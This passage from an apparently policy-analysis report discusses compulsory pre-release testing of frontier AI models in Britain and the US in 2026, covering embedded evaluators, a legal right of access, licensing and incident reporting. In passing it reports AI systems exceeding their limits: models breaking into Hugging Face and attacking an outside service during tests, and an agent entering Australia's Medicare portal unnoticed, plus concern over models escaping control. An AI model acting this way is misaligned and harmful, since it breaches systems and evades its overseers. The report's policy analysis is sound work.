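| Illinois | Private auditors | The state, through its audit law | A possible breach of state law |

The US federal government has more power over AI developers than the table suggests. It has no law to make a company submit a model for testing, but the June export order showed that it can stop the company from supplying that model abroad. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government will bear this in mind when officials ask for access.

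### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the companies offered two private alternatives to government testing. On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

An outside evaluator embedded in a company could raise risks that arise during internal testing, when a test just before release would come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was evaluating them internally, and an embedded evaluator might have asked beforehand what would happen if the barrier failed. However, the company decides whom to admit and what to show them, and it can end the arrangement. Four days after Amodei's essay, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen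 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

The other alternative is the White House accord, under which six technology companies are to hire external auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. A company that hires a lenient auditor, or none, risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

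Even if both schemes work well, government institutes will still have plenty of work. An evaluator inside Anthropic may know the company's models well but can't compare them with OpenAI's, because neither company would want a rival's tester to take its secrets back to a competitor. AISI tests both companies' models. It can also draw on the NCSC's knowledge of real attackers and examine open-weight models from developers that have made no commitments.

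Auditors also need oversight. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories and inspectors, approve the firms that meet them. AISI would need to see enough models itself to know what a competent audit looks like. The role would also take AISI beyond its present remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

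### The case for a legal right of access

Supporters of compulsory testing worry most that developers will refuse access to their models. MPs reported in 2024 that AISI had failed to get some developers' models before release. In September 2026, it did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should not need companies' permission to look inside their systems and should consider "making transparency a condition of operating here".

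Such a law would have been of limited help with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had supplied the model only to American organisations, so Britain could not have threatened to take it off the British market. Parliament could have tied the duty to Anthropic's other products. But if the White House had told the company to hold the model back, as some British officials suspected, Anthropic would have had to disobey one of the two governments, probably the British one.

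The argument about delay is stronger. None of the announced agreements sets a minimum testing period, and AISI had only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking risks. A law could reserve two weeks to test every major model, which is short compared with the months a developer spends building it. Developers would also know the timetable in advance, which they often say they want.

Compulsory testing would matter most for companies that do not volunteer. At present, a company that cooperates pays for engineers to help the testers and risks a critical report, while a rival that stays away avoids both. Meta has no announced agreement with either institute, although one of its models attacked an outside service during a safety test. In 2025 Meta also declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but it cannot opt out of the AI Act in the same way.

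A legal right of access to models would close only one of the ten gaps in British policy that the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in November. The committee also listed gaps in controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, in the reporting of incidents, and in the power to stop a dangerous project. If AISI could demand a model but nobody could act on its findings, the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

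Some campaigners want licensing instead. ControlAI, which lobbies for tighter limits on advanced AI, proposes three tiers of licence for models trained above certain amounts of computing power. The regulator it wants would also prohibit some capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission, break out of a controlled environment or improve itself autonomously. Under licensing, a developer needs approval before it proceeds, whereas a right of access lets it proceed unless somebody objects. Licensing therefore relies much more on the tests, which can miss a danger or exaggerate one.

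Legislators would also have to decide what counts as the model. eWeek points out that a rule could cover the base model alone or an agent with tools, login details and network access. The same model may be harmless in a chat window but dangerous with an internet connection, so a law that covered only the base model would miss many of the conditions in which the 2026 accidents happened. Covering every agent, however, would extend the law to thousands of businesses that only use a model someone else built.

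### What compulsion could cost

The oldest objection to compulsory testing is that legislation is too slow. When Labour, then in opposition, called for binding rules at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak replied, "Legislation takes time, and we need to move faster", according to Data Center Dynamics. He was partly right. AISI was testing unreleased models within about three months, whereas the EU gained its power to evaluate models more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. But Britain could have started with voluntary tests and legislated later. Labour came to power in July 2024 and still had not passed the binding rules it had wanted more than two years later.

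A legal duty might also slow down sharing. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes, internal guidance and weekly meetings that no announced agreement required. A company that fears a penalty may ask its lawyers to approve each document and hand over only what the law specifies. The EU's experience is weak evidence for this worry. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos 5 only after months of talks, while AISI had tested it before release. But the Commission, not ENISA, has the power to demand a model, so the comparison is better evidence of Britain's good relations with Anthropic than of the effects of compulsion.

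Companies may also become less candid if the testers can punish them. OpenAI kept sharing models after AISI's damaging report on GPT-6 Astra, but nobody knows whether it would have done so if the report could have led to a fine. The Commons committee wants a separate regulator, but that regulator would still rely on AISI's evidence, so companies would have reason to be careful about what they showed AISI. One remedy would be to bar the regulator from fining a company for a fault that the company disclosed voluntarily and repaired promptly.

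Staff are a more immediate constraint. AISI studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, or roughly 15 a year. For illustration, if seven developers each released four important models a year, a duty to test all of them would mean 28 tests a year, almost double that rate. Newer models also need longer tests. Parliament could avoid this problem by giving AISI the right to test models without a duty to test them all, which is the kind of discretion the Commission has.

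Finally, companies might keep their products out of a country with strict rules. In 2024, for example, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so it has less bargaining power. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned in Infosecurity Magazine that "heavy-handed regulation" could stifle British competitiveness, although she welcomed the government's interest in incident reporting.

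Anthropic, at least, would find it awkward to leave over compulsory testing, because Amodei now wants something similar in law. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reported that he proposed legislation in a second essay in November that would include risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators. A company that already pays for such work also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same.

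These drawbacks are a stronger reason for a narrow law than for no law. Such a law could guarantee testers a minimum amount of access to every large developer's models and time to test them, and leave deeper cooperation voluntary. Little would change for companies that already work closely with AISI, but other large developers would have to start cooperating.

### The chances of an American law

Federal law could settle whether testing is compulsory for most of the leading companies, since they are American. The groups that signed ARI's letter want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They also want Congress to let states go further, so that a weak federal law cannot displace a strong state one.

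The elections of November 2026 improved their chances, but not enough to overcome a presidential veto. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and wants AI development to slow down, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic members of the House in the new Congress. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even with every Democrat in favour it would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House, so every Democrat would have to be joined by 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives (author's arithmetic).

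Trump opposes binding rules. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". 80,000 Hours therefore expects more from measures attached to bills he would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Its first suggestion is proper funding for CAISSI. This would let the centre test more of the models it receives, but companies could still refuse to supply them. 80,000 Hours also sees signs of very large majorities for protecting whistleblowers and for requiring companies to report incidents to Congress.

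### The British government's position in December 2026

The British government still relied on voluntary testing. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation might eventually form part of its approach, but pointed out that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two months later, AISI missed Mythos 5.1. Downing Street said on 1 December that Burnham had "asked" AI companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report, so its response to the MPs who want a regulator is due by mid-January.

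The UK government's immediate plans concern incidents. In October Narayan said that ministers would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address loss of control, with provisions on "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and on reviewing serious cases. AISI, the NCSC and the digital department would also work out how to contain an AI agent that is out of control. Including near misses is useful because regulators may learn as much from a model that almost escapes from a test as from one that succeeds.

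The plans were no clearer by December. 10 Downing Street said the bill would make operators of essential services, such as energy and water, report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. The only amendment Downing Street mentioned was a commitment to review whether the rules should apply to government services. Downing Street did not repeat Narayan's promises on loss of control or near misses, so the October amendments may still be coming, or ministers may have scaled them back. The omission of government services is also awkward, because a cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools.

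The effect of incident reporting will depend on details that ministers have not settled. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of the security firm Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that it depends on which organisations have to report, which models count as frontier and what counts as an incident. He also noted that an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal and that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. A 24-hour deadline is of little use if nobody notices the incident, so companies would need to monitor their agents as they run. Whitehouse had asked for something similar in August.

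Burnham's larger aim is for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree his Manchester Compact at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He proposes four guardrails: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

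Independent checking is the guardrail closest to compulsory testing, but Burnham has not said whether the experts would have a legal right to see a model. Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported in Lithuanian that he had promised, in an earlier speech, a single set of global standards to secure "transparency and access". A G20 agreement is usually a political promise, so each member would have to pass its own law to give testers such a right. The G20 also works by consensus and includes China and the United States, whose president rejects guardrails. Burnham admitted to MPs that the world could not wait until the summit to act. He can ask Parliament for a right of access sooner, without the other members' consent.
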